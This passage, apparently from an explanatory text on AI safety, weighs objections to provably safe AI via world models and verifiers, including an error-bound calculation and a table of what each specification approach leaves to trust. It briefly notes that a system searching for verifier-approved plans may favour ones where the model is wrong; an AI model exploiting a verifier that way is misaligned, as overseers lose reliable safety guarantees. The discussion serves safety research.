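Critics object that the difficulty has moved from the specification to the world model. Biology and much of chemistry have no complete set of formal rules from which a program could calculate an action's effects. Some defenders answer that physicists already know the laws behind everyday events and that engineers have good formal models of their own fields. The critics reply that deriving even the freezing of water from those laws takes many approximations, which people chose with the help of experiments. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this, noting that even with perfect physics, nobody could determine whether a molecule is poisonous without facts about human cells.

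A second objection is that proving a program harms nothing else is much harder than proving it meets its own specification. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in a remote database, so the verifier would need a model of every system the program might contact. One reply is to design important software and hardware, including such databases, so that people can prove them secure against a stated class of attackers instead. This is more realistic, but it no longer establishes that the AI system itself is safe, and the system could still do harm through anything left unprotected.

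Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies of their own to the claim that the world is too complex to model. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a plan that is provably safe over $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With an error rate of one in a thousand, the formula gives only 37 per cent after 1,000 steps. Keeping the figure at 99 per cent over the same number of steps would require an error rate of about one in 100,000. The formula also applies only if $\varepsilon$ holds for the actions the system actually chooses. A system that searches for plans the verifier will accept may end up favouring those where the model is wrong.

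Their second reply is that if an AI system can plan well enough to be a serious danger, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing than it sounds, because a dangerous system needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a verifier must not wrongly approve any harmful plan and so needs a world model that is accurate for a much wider range of plans.

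The third reply is stronger. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. A doctor who reads in such a model that the body removes a quarter of the drug every hour can object that this is false for some patients.

### What each approach leaves to trust

The medicine assistant makes it easier to compare what people would have to accept without proof.

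| Approach | Possible specification | What has to be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Detector in the specification | if a second network recognises a question about doses, the assistant refers the user to a pharmacist | that the detector recognises such questions |
| Activation pattern | every input that switches the neurons as known dose questions do leads to a referral | that real dose questions fit the pattern |
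| Bounds on answers | with a probability of at least 99%, the answer to a given prompt names no dose above a listed limit | that the check reads doses correctly and the tested prompts resemble real ones |
| World model | no patient who follows the advice ever has more than 3,000 mg in the body | the removal rates, the limit, and the assumption about what patients do |

Detectors and checks are the easiest to test, because outsiders can run them on new examples and compare the results with human judgements. Activation patterns are less convenient, because developers have to find new ones after every retraining.

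A world model written as equations is the only one of the four whose main assumptions an expert can read and correct directly. Replacing the equations with a trained simulator removes this advantage, because the simulator's weights are as hard to read as a detector's. Equations are the better choice for a drug with known removal rates, but nobody has such equations for a chatbot that answers any question, so a detector or a check may be all that is available there.
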